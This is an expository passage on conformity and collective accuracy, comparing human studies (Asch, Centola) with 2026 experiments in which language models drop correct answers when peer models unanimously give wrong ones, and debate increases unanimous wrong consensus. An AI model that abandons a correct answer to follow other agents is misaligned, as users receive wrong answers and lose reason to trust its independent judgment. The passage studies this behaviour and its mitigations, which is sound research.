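If accurate people tend to resist influence, a group could also pay more attention to those who change their answers least. *Improving Collective Estimations Using Resistance to Social Influence* proposes a method based on this idea. The method could backfire on questions that people tend to answer confidently but wrongly. *Networked crowds answer tricky questions poorly* distinguishes these "tricky" questions from difficult ones and found that they strongly affected a group's final accuracy, even when people exchanged answers anonymously. Participants who had admitted to being undecided accounted for most of the learning. A department might therefore let its doctors answer "don't know" instead of making them choose A or B.

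Getting people's opinions before they learn the majority view is harder with new entrants, because the majority view exists before they arrive. A hospital department could ask each new doctor to write down her reading of the clinical trials on her first day, before anyone tells her what the others prescribe. Deutsch and Gerard found that people who first wrote down their own answers conformed much less. But writing down an answer could also make a new doctor hold on to a mistake that her colleagues would have corrected.

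### Protecting dissent

A single ally greatly reduced conformity in Asch's experiments, so a department that protects a few dissenters may also make it easier for others to disagree. Changing the majority view may require more dissenters.

In a 2018 experiment by Damon Centola and colleagues, members of online groups repeatedly paired up to name a pictured face and earned money when they chose the same name. After each group had settled on a name, the researchers added people who always used a different one. The other members usually switched to that name once these people made up about a quarter of the group, while smaller minorities had little effect.

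Neither name for the face was true or false, and people had good reason to use whichever name their partners would use. The experiment therefore shows that a committed minority can overturn a convention, but not that such minorities tend to replace false beliefs with true ones. A minority committed to a false belief could use the same method.

A true minority view has an advantage when some people judge the evidence. In the earlier example, 40 percent of newcomers follow the majority and the rest are right 70 percent of the time. While the worse treatment, A, is ahead, 58 percent of newcomers choose it. If people who always chose B replaced a little over 14 percent of newcomers, fewer than half would choose A and its majority would shrink. People committed to A would have to replace more than 39 percent of newcomers to shrink a majority for B.

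But a department that protects dissent has to do so before it knows who is right. If the majority already favors B, the better treatment, 18 percent of newcomers choose A. If 14 percent of newcomers are permanently committed to A, the share choosing A rises to 29 percent. The patients of these newcomers receive the worse treatment, and the group's beliefs don't improve.

Dissenters do less harm in Mayo-Wilson and colleagues' model, where doctors have favourite treatments. These doctors prescribe a favourite against the evidence less and less often, and they can learn from their colleagues that another treatment is better. Minority views also last longer when people learn slowly or the network is sparse, but agreement then takes longer when the majority is right.

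How a group rewards its members may affect how often they dissent. *Self-serving incentives impair collective decisions by increasing conformity* argues that people conform more when they act in their own interest, which makes the group's decisions worse. This fits the cascade model, in which a doctor who cares only about her own accuracy has no reason to reveal her evidence when the majority view outweighs it.

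### Making members harder to sway

Instead of protecting dissenters, a group could train or instruct all its members to resist the majority. Recent experiments on language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, make it possible to measure the drawbacks of this approach. Researchers can ask a model a question without showing it any other answers, then ask again with answers attributed to other models. The model has no record of its first answer unless the researchers include it.

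In *Conformity Mitigations in Large Language Models Lie on a Single Resistance–Receptivity Frontier*, Hussain and Nielbo (2026) tested how 23 open-weight models responded to peers who all gave the same wrong answer. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, these peers overturned 22.8 percent of the answers that models had got right alone. They overturned 54.8 percent on GPQA, a harder science test, and 71 percent on SimpleQA, which asks for facts without offering options.

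Hussain and Nielbo define resistance as the share of correct answers a model keeps when its peers give wrong ones, and receptivity as how often a model that was wrong adopts the answer of peers who are right. Methods that demanded an immediate answer generally raised resistance but lowered receptivity, whereas an instruction that only made models better at weighing evidence would raise both. The strongest immediate-answer method raised resistance on MMLU by 7.9 percentage points and lowered receptivity by 15.3. Another instruction by Hussain and Nielbo told models to decide on the merits and favour neither side, and it raised resistance by 4.9 points and lowered receptivity by 10.7.

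The strongest method is therefore worthwhile only if a model is right and its peers are wrong almost twice as often as the reverse. Suppose a model is right 75 percent of the time, regardless of whether its peers are right. If the peers' unanimous answer is right more than about 61 percent of the time, the method makes the model less accurate overall.

Asking models to reason step by step before answering was a partial exception. It raised resistance by 7.2 points and receptivity by 9.6 in MMLU subjects where a model can work out the answer, such as mathematics, but made no clear difference to either in subjects that depend on recall. A correct derivation gives the model evidence that doesn't come from its peers, whereas an instruction to be firm only changes how it weighs the evidence it already has.

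Hu (2026), in *One Axis, No Brake*, argues that it is hard to block only the harmful changes of mind. A change is harmful if the original answer was right, so a filter can identify harmful changes only as well as it can identify right answers. The best available signals of whether an answer was right were informative but far from perfect in all six model families Hu tested. When most models in a group started out wrong, the group usually settled on a wrong consensus, and increasing its size from 6 to 24 members did not help. Avoiding false unanimity at the start helped more. Models abandoned correct answers about 2.2 times as often when all their peers gave the same wrong answer as when the peers were divided.

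Discussion can also make a group's agreement a weaker sign that its answer is right, without making its answers much worse. *Who Convinced Whom?* (Batra, Thukral and colleagues, 2026) compared two kinds of three-model groups: those that debated and those whose members reconsidered their answers alone. In two of the three models tested, debate was only about one percentage point more accurate than a majority vote of independent answers. But unanimous wrong answers were 3.1 to 7.4 points more common after debate than when members reconsidered alone.

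A dissenter doesn't always reduce conformity in models as it does in people. In Hussain and Nielbo's experiment, one peer who gave the right answer reduced conformity on MMLU by 7.5 points, but one who gave a different wrong answer made little difference. Asch's participants, by contrast, conformed much less even when the dissenter was further from the truth than the majority. Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani (2026), in *LLMs Trust Their Own*, gave models and their peers group labels, some of them meaningless, and found that a correct ally from the same group as the majority made no clear difference. Step-by-step reasoning again helped, reducing conformity to an unlabelled wrong majority from 13.3 to 6.7 percent.

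These models received scripted answers and had no colleagues to offend, so the percentages don't carry over to a hospital. The largest models in Hussain and Nielbo's study also had only 70 billion parameters, and stronger systems may behave differently. But the trade-off applies to people too. A doctor who learns only to distrust majorities will reject good advice along with bad. Checking the original trial data gives her a way to tell them apart, but it takes time she could spend with patients, and it won't help if the trials are misleading.
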